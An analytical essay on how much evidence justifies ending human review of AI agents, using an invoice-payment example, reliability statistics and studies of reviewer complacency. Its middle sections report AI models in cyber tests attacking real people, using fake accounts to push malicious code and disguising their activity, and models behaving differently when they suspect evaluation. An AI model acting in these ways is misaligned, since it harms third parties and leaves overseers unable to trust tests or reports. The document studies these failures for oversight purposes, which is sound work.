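Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar example in 1993. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it before the test started.

Such a belief might come from the developer's record. If all of a developer's previous *n* products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92%. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure resemblance for software. AI developers use the same kind of argument. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (a tendency to act against what its developers intend) unlikely in the current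 ones. Anthropic supports this claim with separate arguments about training and testing, which it needs because a handful of earlier models is weak evidence alone.

Regulators have mostly judged safety-critical software by how developers build it. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase of the aviation standard of the time, software must have a very low failure probability, nobody can demonstrate that it does, and some other, insufficient method is accepted instead. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority admitting that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that such tests can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

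This approach may well produce good software. Bell's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But their owners learned how reliable the switches were from years of use across very many copies.

Conservative Bayesian methods aim to use only the part of a prior belief that someone can defend. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) let an assessor state a partial belief, and they assume the worst about whatever she leaves unstated. Suppose the head of finance is 90% sure that an agent never errs but won't guess how often it errs if she is wrong. After *n* clean cases, the worst possibility is an error rate of about 1/*n*, because a much higher rate would probably have produced an error already and a much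 lower one would do less harm. On that assumption, she needs about 47,000 clean cases before a $5 review of a $10 million payment stops being worthwhile. If she is only 50% sure, she needs about 330,000.

System B needed 91 cases with the same 90%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from the claim that a bad version would err in a tenth of cases. The conservative method removes that claim but provides no basis for the 90%.

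### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Anyone who arrives at a very small probability has used an argument to get there, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. A calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

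Suppose an expert calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the probability that the calculation is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about 1,000 times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

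Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, so one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Physicists make mistakes too, even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

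The main example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw. It did contain one, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but it depended on new assumptions that could also be wrong.

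If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. The objection that the flaw could just as easily have led to an overestimate would be a good one if the estimate were 30%.

The same applies to payments. Suppose the vendor produces a careful argument that its new agent's error rate on $10 million invoices is one in 10 million, well below the simple threshold of one in 1.2 million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the error rate in that case is one in 1,000, the overall error probability is about one in 900,000. That is above the threshold, so the $5 review is worth doing. For a $1,000 payment, allowing for a flawed argument in the same way doesn't change the decision.

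Working harder on the first argument has limited value here. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that a second one holds if the first fails. They praise a study of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, might create a dangerous black hole. The study argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers still see. Even so, the resulting numbers should not be taken at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance that he had overlooked something is far larger than that.

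AI companies have begun to deal with this explicitly. Anthropic sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that it has considered the right threats, and lists ways the argument could fail. In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. This is roughly what Ord and colleagues would call an increase in P(flawed).

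### Cases the tests don't reach

The reasoning so far depends on the tested cases resembling the ones that matter. A clean record is evidence about a particular system under particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

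Conditions can change even if no one modifies the agent. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs, such as a wave of invoices from a new country, from a change in the right answer to the same input, as when a tax rule changes. Ending the reviews may also change conditions. A fraudster who learns that no person checks large payments has a new reason to forge one, so the agent's record from when a clerk was checking may not predict how it will perform afterward.

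The agent often changes too. Alenezi points out that a provider may update the underlying model, so an agent never reaches a final version that its owners can test. If the provider updates the model every two months, the invoice company sees about 8,300 invoices per version, and processing them all without an error shows only that the version's error rate is below about one in 2,800. Discarding all the old evidence would be too strict, since most updates are improvements. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make software, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

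A company can accept all this when the errors are ordinary. It lets the agent make some mistakes, notices them and corrects the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this idea to distinguish low-stakes from high-stakes situations in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. They can then keep training the system on its mistakes, and the main problem is to give it a good objective. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do unacceptable damage before retraining takes effect, so the system has to get those decisions right the first time.

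Unlike buying printer paper, paying $10 million to an unfamiliar account is high-stakes. The stakes depend on how quickly a mistake can be corrected as well as how large the loss would be, which is why a 48-hour hold on transfers helps.

Testers simulate high-stakes situations to find errors before they cause real harm, but the tests can cause harm too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network and had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it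 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of them, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. AISI had allowed internet access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have, so the new limits make the tests safer but probably also less realistic.

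### Models that suspect a test

An aircraft's software can't behave better because an inspector is present. A language model might, and the current evidence on this is awkward.

After the incident with the real developer, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

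Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no misbehaviour, but the model suspects it is being tested in 900 of them. If suspicion never affects its behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, just the other 100 tests show how it acts otherwise, and the upper bound is about 3%. The truth is probably between these two cases, since a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

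Anthropic has tried to measure when a model acts on its awareness of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators using tools that read a model's internal states linked a choice Mythos 5.2 made to awareness of a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

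It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse when it suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So suspicion of a test can make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

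Anthropic had seen confusion between simulated and real environments before. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models broke into other organisations' systems.

More tests of the same kind won't settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, since a model can get good results either because it was trained better or because it knows it is being tested. Comparing how the same model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't could settle it, if researchers can create tests that the model doesn't recognise.

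Watching models in real use would avoid some of these problems, but it depends on noticing what they do. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this possible are weakening. If a monitor catches 30% of errors, the number of clean cases needed rises from 360 to 1,200. If nobody knows what share it catches, a clean record can't put a bound on the error rate.

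### Evidence other than a clean record

Formal verification avoids sampling, because a mathematical proof that a program has some property covers every input, including those no tester would think of. This has been too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI may be reducing the work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. That theorem is about numbers, but proving things about programs takes the same kind of work.

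In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. Their more lasting objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. In 2011 they added that nobody was counting how often a "proved" property turned out false in practice. Machine checking has since made errors in the proof itself much less of a worry than errors in the description.

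At the invoice company, a developer could prove that the payment software around the agent never sends money to an account missing from an approved list and never pays more than the purchase order allows. The developer could not prove that an invoice is genuine, because "genuine" has no formal definition that the software could check. The company could therefore stop reviewing payments for the errors that the proofs exclude and have its reviewer concentrate on new accounts.

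Near misses are another source of evidence. Disasters are rare, but the smaller failures that could lead to them are often common enough to count. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against the smaller, more frequent accidents it also predicts. Suppose the agent accepts forged bank details once in 10,000 invoices of all sizes, and the bank's own check misses one forgery in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one lost payment per million invoices, and the company could estimate both rates without losing $10 million.

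The multiplication is valid only if the two checks fail independently, and a forgery good enough to fool the agent is probably better than average at fooling the bank. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several separately written programs and compare their answers. The programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the combination is more reliable than one program but much less reliable than it would be if the failures were independent. Near misses are also easy to overlook. Anthropic's first search for the internet incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The company later discovered that it had left out a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A further search of about 481 million found no others of similar severity.

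An agent could also learn when to ask for help. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trial and error, and they guarantee only that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, which is not enough if one mistake can be fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor instead. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances over all steps, which is the probability that no catastrophe ever happens.

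They first show that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Under extra assumptions, they found an algorithm whose overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

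The assumptions matter more than usual here. The mentor's action in one case must be nearly as safe in similar cases, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The agent must also know in advance what family of rules the mentor's behaviour belongs to, and that family must be simple enough to learn. Even the family of cutoff rules ("approve anything below some amount") fails this test if an adversary can choose each case exactly, though it passes if the adversary can choose only a spread of possible cases. Natural variation in invoices might satisfy that last condition, but a fraudster who tailors one forged invoice to the agent's weak spot does not.

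The theorem also describes behavior over a very long run, and it guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor. The invoice company can't use it to calculate how many payments must pass before the $10 million reviews can stop. It does suggest another way to end the reviews, in which the agent stops asking about each type of payment once it has seen a person handle enough similar cases.

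## What the human reviewer adds as systems improve

The calculations so far used a fixed catch rate of 60% for the invoice clerk, however good the agent became. Any argument for human review, whether based on doubt about the agent or on the size of the payment, depends on the reviewer catching a fair share of the errors. But the catch rate probably falls as errors become rarer, because people who almost never find a mistake tend to check less carefully.

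Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the clerk's catch rate falls with it from 60% to an illustrative 5%. The clerk used to stop six errors in every 1,000 payments, and now he stops one in every 20,000. The company is still better off, because uncaught errors have fallen from four in every 1,000 payments to about one. But all of that improvement came from the agent, and the clerk now adds almost nothing.

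### Why people stop catching errors

One explanation is that people pay less attention when there is little to find. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, presents a model in which a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so the two together can do worse than a person with a weaker AI. The study tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, according to a summary by the writer Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

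People also defer to machines when the evidence in front of them points the other way, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong they in effect caught the error only about 20% of the time. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment shows that people can come to defer to a machine after only a few correct suggestions. It doesn't show how rare errors affect attention, because the errors were far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

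*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight. A reviewer can therefore miss the AI's errors and also overrule it when it is right.

Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for the share of cases, *h*, that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

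*h* = γ / (φ × *p* + γ)

Here *p* is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people gain skill from working on cases the AI gets wrong, and γ is how fast they lose skill on cases they leave to it. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 67% of cases when the AI errs in half of them, 91% when it errs in a tenth, and 99.9% when it errs in one in a thousand, so the AI would then save hardly any work.

The formula assumes that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If they learned just as much by actively checking correct answers, working half the cases would be enough at any error rate. The truth is probably in between, and where it falls strongly affects whether a company can keep its reviewers competent at a reasonable price.

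### Paying a clerk to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, found that paying reviewers to stay attentive becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of the model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

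A company gives a worker the AI's output, and the worker chooses how carefully to check it. Checking takes effort, which the company can't observe. It sees only whether the final answer is correct, so it pays for correct answers. The answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error.

Suppose careful checking is worth $5 of effort to the clerk and catches 60% of errors, while approving without looking takes no effort and catches none. The company pays him a bonus for each correct payment. If he doesn't look, he still gets the bonus whenever the agent is right, so checking raises his chance of getting it only by *p* × 0.6. He gains from checking only if

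*p* × 0.6 × bonus > $5

The bonus for each correct payment has to exceed $833 when the agent errs in 1% of cases, and about $8,300 when it errs in 0.1%. These amounts match the losses above which a review was worth its cost to the company, because the clerk makes the same calculation with his bonus in place of the company's money.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with a fixed bonus per correct answer, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Under more elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, the payment must still grow without limit as errors become rarer, although the proof allows it to grow more slowly. Random spot checks, for example, mostly find correct answers whether or not the clerk looked.

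Much of the cost of getting the clerk to check comes from two assumptions in the model, that the company cannot see his effort and that it cannot fine him. If the company could see his effort, it could pay him $5 for each careful check. A fine of $8,300 for each error he let through would give him the same incentive at much lower cost to the company, but few clerks would sign that contract. The model's clerk is also purely self-interested, whereas many real clerks check because it is their job. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in an article about Bastani and Cachon's research, doubts that professional norms can sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

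According to the article, a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The article recommends an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the invoice agent made nearly all its mistakes on foreign currencies, the clerk could concentrate on those invoices, where *p* would be high enough to make his attention worthwhile. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors reached a related conclusion earlier. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains that a firm might leave a decision to a person even when the AI would decide better, because having the authority motivates the person to be attentive.

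Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the company corrupts one invoice in 50 and pays the clerk only for catching those, a bonus of about $417 per catch is enough to make checking worth the clerk's effort. The bonus averages $5 per invoice, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. The clerk must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and someone has to make sure the planted payments never go out.

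*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which dynamic incentives improved the performance of people working with an AI. But the incentives also increased their mental load, and they completed fewer tasks.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI malfunctioning. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians received recommendations they believed came from an AI that had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set the recommendations themselves. Over four blocks of ten recordings, they lowered the accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block,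 they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra sign of a serious malfunction.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The AI was wrong every time in the last block, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. The 58% is close to the 60% assumed for the invoice clerk, but with only two possible answers, a physician who tossed a coin would have caught about half the errors.

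The first block shows a different problem for human review. The AI was right on about nine in ten recordings, while physicians using its help were right on about eight in ten. If the physicians caught none of the AI's errors, they must have overruled almost 10% of its correct recommendations. If they caught all of its errors, they must have overruled about 21%. The invoice example assumed a much lower rate, with the clerk wrongly stopping 1% of correct payments.

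Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, and the hope was that physicians would defend an opinion they had already formed. The technique didn't help, and in the last block these physicians got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial, unassisted answers had not become less accurate, so they must have abandoned correct answers to agree with a machine that was always wrong. Their confidence in those initial answers still fell over the experiment. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

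The study has limits. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students and 11 were experienced doctors. They worked in a laboratory without a patient or any other clinical information. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Nobody can tell whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched images caused the last block's results. Errors also became more common during the experiment, not rarer, so it is evidence that reviewers can overlook a breakdown but doesn't test how attentive they are after a system has worked well for two years.

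### Teams compared with their better member

Adding a person often makes a good AI worse, as it did in the first block. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

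For oversight, it matters whether the person or the AI was better alone, and the average combines both cases. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one of the experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. In an experiment with the same design but photographs of birds, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

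Most of those experiments used AI from before large language models became common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and they found much the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

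These averages are weaker evidence against human review than they seem. They mostly count every mistake equally. If a clerk wrongly stops ten orders of printer paper but catches a forged $10 million invoice, the team's accuracy falls even though the clerk has saved the company far more than the delays cost. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person also made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only hold a payment for a second check can do less damage.

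### How agents can wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they need to intervene. They say current AI agents make this worse because the person who uses an agent usually also supervises it, and has to follow long plans, tool calls and explanations that appear faster than anyone can read them.

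Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of their work. A tired user may approve a fluent, confident summary without checking the work it describes. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours more summaries of that kind, and the next version's work becomes easier to approve and harder to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, though they present it as a risk and not as something they have observed.

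They suggest remedies for both the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. To keep reviewers thinking when they approve an action, a developer could have them record their own view first or, before a consequential step, ask what would change their mind. To save reviewers' attention, the agent could work freely within set limits and present related actions as one batch, after software has checked whatever needs no judgement. An organisation could plant errors for reviewers to catch, watch whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, and audit past decisions. It could also schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure they neither profit from approving nor have to meet an output target.

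The heart-sound trial, published three months later, is evidence against recording one's own view first, at least as the only remedy. Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single measure is enough, and they note that breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working even when a reviewer's judgement is failing. They also admit that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the metric instead of doing the job.

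Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent takes actions somebody has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns a page to evaluate, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree that better tools would help, but say that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. Their case is strongest on attention and deference, which many experiments have studied. The evidence that supervising agents causes lasting damage is weaker. It comes from self-reports and from studies of other activities, such as a small study that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model.

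### A reviewer who said no

People sometimes catch serious errors, including ones that a machine has tried to hide. During UK AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 pressed a software developer to accept malicious code, and the developer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, when someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. At AISI, security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

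Unlike the clerk, the developer was looking at code from strangers, so he had no record of good work to make him less careful. He maintained the project, so he presumably knew the code well, and he gained nothing by approving. These conditions are close to those that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But one success can't establish a catch rate, and AISI was not reassured. It wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

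### What a nominal reviewer is worth

In the earlier example of a $10 million payment by an agent that errs once in 1,000 times, the expected loss without review is $10,000. The table shows how a clerk's review changes that.

| Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $500 | $9,500 |

The stakes are the same in both rows, but the second clerk provides one twelfth of the protection. To match the first clerk, the company would need 18 clerks like the second, each checking independently.

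At $5, even the second clerk is worth having if he does no harm, but believing that he catches 60% of errors, as the first clerk does, is an expensive mistake. Suppose a two-day hold with a phone call to the supplier costs $3,000 and would catch 70% of the errors that get past the clerk. With the first clerk, the hold would save $2,800, less than its cost, so the company would sensibly decide against it. With the second, it would save $6,650. A company that has the second clerk but thinks it has the first will therefore turn down a safeguard worth more than twice its cost. This mistake costs more as payments get larger, so high stakes are a better reason to find a safeguard that works than to keep an ineffective signature.

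Doubt about the agent leads to a similar problem, because the company also uses the clerk's checks to judge how reliable the agent is. If the clerk's catch rate falls from 60% to 5% while the agent stays the same, he reports eleven-twelfths fewer errors, and the agent appears to have improved greatly. The company needed 360 clean cases from a perfect auditor to justify ending review of $1,000 payments, but it would need 7,200 from a clerk who catches 5% of errors.

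The company therefore has to measure the catch rate. It can't infer this from the approval rate, since a careful reviewer of a good agent and a careless reviewer of any agent both approve nearly everything. It also can't wait for real errors in the largest payments. With four $10 million invoices a year and one error in 1,000, the first error would take 250 years on average. Instead, the company could send the head of finance one forged $10 million invoice a month and tell the bank not to pay it. If she caught all 12 in a year, the company could be fairly confident that she catches at least 78% of forgeries like those. She would also see three forgeries for every genuine invoice, so errors would no longer be rare for her, even if the agent almost never made one.

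## Whether the size of the harm can be enough by itself

Under the review rule, a $10 million payment needs a human check only if the agent's error probability is above some threshold, however low. But some people think a large enough loss justifies requiring human approval whatever the probability, so no audit result could be a reason to drop the requirement. To defend this, they need a decision rule that doesn't multiply the loss by its probability.

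### Choosing by the worst outcome

The best-known candidate for a decision rule based only on the size of the harm is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities.

Suppose auditors could somehow establish that a new agent gets only one $10 million invoice in 10 million wrong. A review still costs $5.

| Option | Expected loss | Worst outcome |
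|---|---|---|
| The agent pays without approval | $1 | $10,000,000 |
| A person who never misses an error approves first | $5 | $5 |
| A person who catches 60% of errors approves first | $5.40 | $10,000,005 |

To minimise its expected loss, the company would let the agent pay alone. Under maximin, it would hire the perfect reviewer, since losing $5 for certain is better than possibly losing $10 million. But real reviewers miss errors. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the company could still lose the $10 million as well as the $5. Strictly applied, maximin then favours letting the agent pay alone, because the most the company could lose that way is $10 million.

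A supporter of human approval can reply that $5 is trivial compared with $10 million, and that the company should choose whichever option makes the disaster less likely. That seems right, but it makes the decision depend on probability again. It also doesn't settle how much the company should pay to reduce the chance of disaster from one in 10 million to one in 25 million.

Maximin gives a stronger reason against requiring human approval if approval could cause a bigger disaster than the agent could. Suppose that holding the payment for approval might, though it is unlikely, lead the supplier to cancel a contract worth $12 million to the company. The worst outcome is then worse with approval than without it, even if the reviewer is perfect. The same is true if the reviewer can change payment details and a criminal might bribe her to send more than the invoice amount. In the Cato Institute's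 *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly objects that precautionary rules forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein (2024) still thinks maximin is sometimes reasonable. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. One example in the paper is the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

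Sunstein starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the option with the slap. Sunstein notes that someone who knew the $100 was 99.99999% likely might choose differently.

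One objection is that this is trivial, because anyone would avoid a possible catastrophe if they had to give up almost nothing to do so. Sunstein agrees that real precautions rarely require so little. Eliminating the worst cases from AI, for example, would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Spending $5 to check a $10 million payment is close to the trivial case, but having a person approve every step of a week-long task is not.

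Some economists object that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person knows the probabilities, and maximin is meant for people who don't. Milton Friedman thought economists could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

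The objection he takes most seriously is that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range, such as 1% to 5%.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution doesn't itself cause very large losses. If a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he would accept strong protective measures, even if some prove unnecessary. But he warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a less severe disaster that was 90% likely.

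Gardiner's argument therefore supports a form of oversight based on uncertainty. Good evidence that the agent errs on one large invoice in 10 million would remove the main reason for using maximin. Gardiner also requires the worst outcome to be realistic, and Sunstein notes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability.

A company can often decide whether to review an agent's work knowing only a range for its error rate. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth having even at the low end. Suppose the head of finance knows only that an agent gets between one in 100,000 and one in 100 invoices wrong. If a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, reviewing a $10 million payment prevents an expected loss of between $60 and $60,000, so she should review it.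 The same review of a $180 order prevents an expected loss of at most $1.08, so she shouldn't. She can make both decisions from the size of the payment, without a better estimate of the agent's reliability.

This is probably the closest the size of the harm comes to being enough by itself, and it still depends on the lowest plausible error probability. If that probability might be as low as one in 10 million, reviewing the large payment might prevent only 60 cents in expected losses.

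### Precautionary principles and ruin

Precautionary principles vary in strictness. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. By this standard, a vendor couldn't oppose a $5 check on the grounds that nobody had proved its agent unreliable. But someone would still have to compare the check's cost with the loss it prevents, because the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

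Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stronger version in *The Precautionary Principle*. If an action is suspected of risking severe harm to the public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and whoever proposes it must prove that. The rule applies because of the size of the possible harm, but near-certainty of safety would satisfy it. Applied to AI, it would therefore base oversight on uncertainty, and few systems could meet the standard for ending that oversight.

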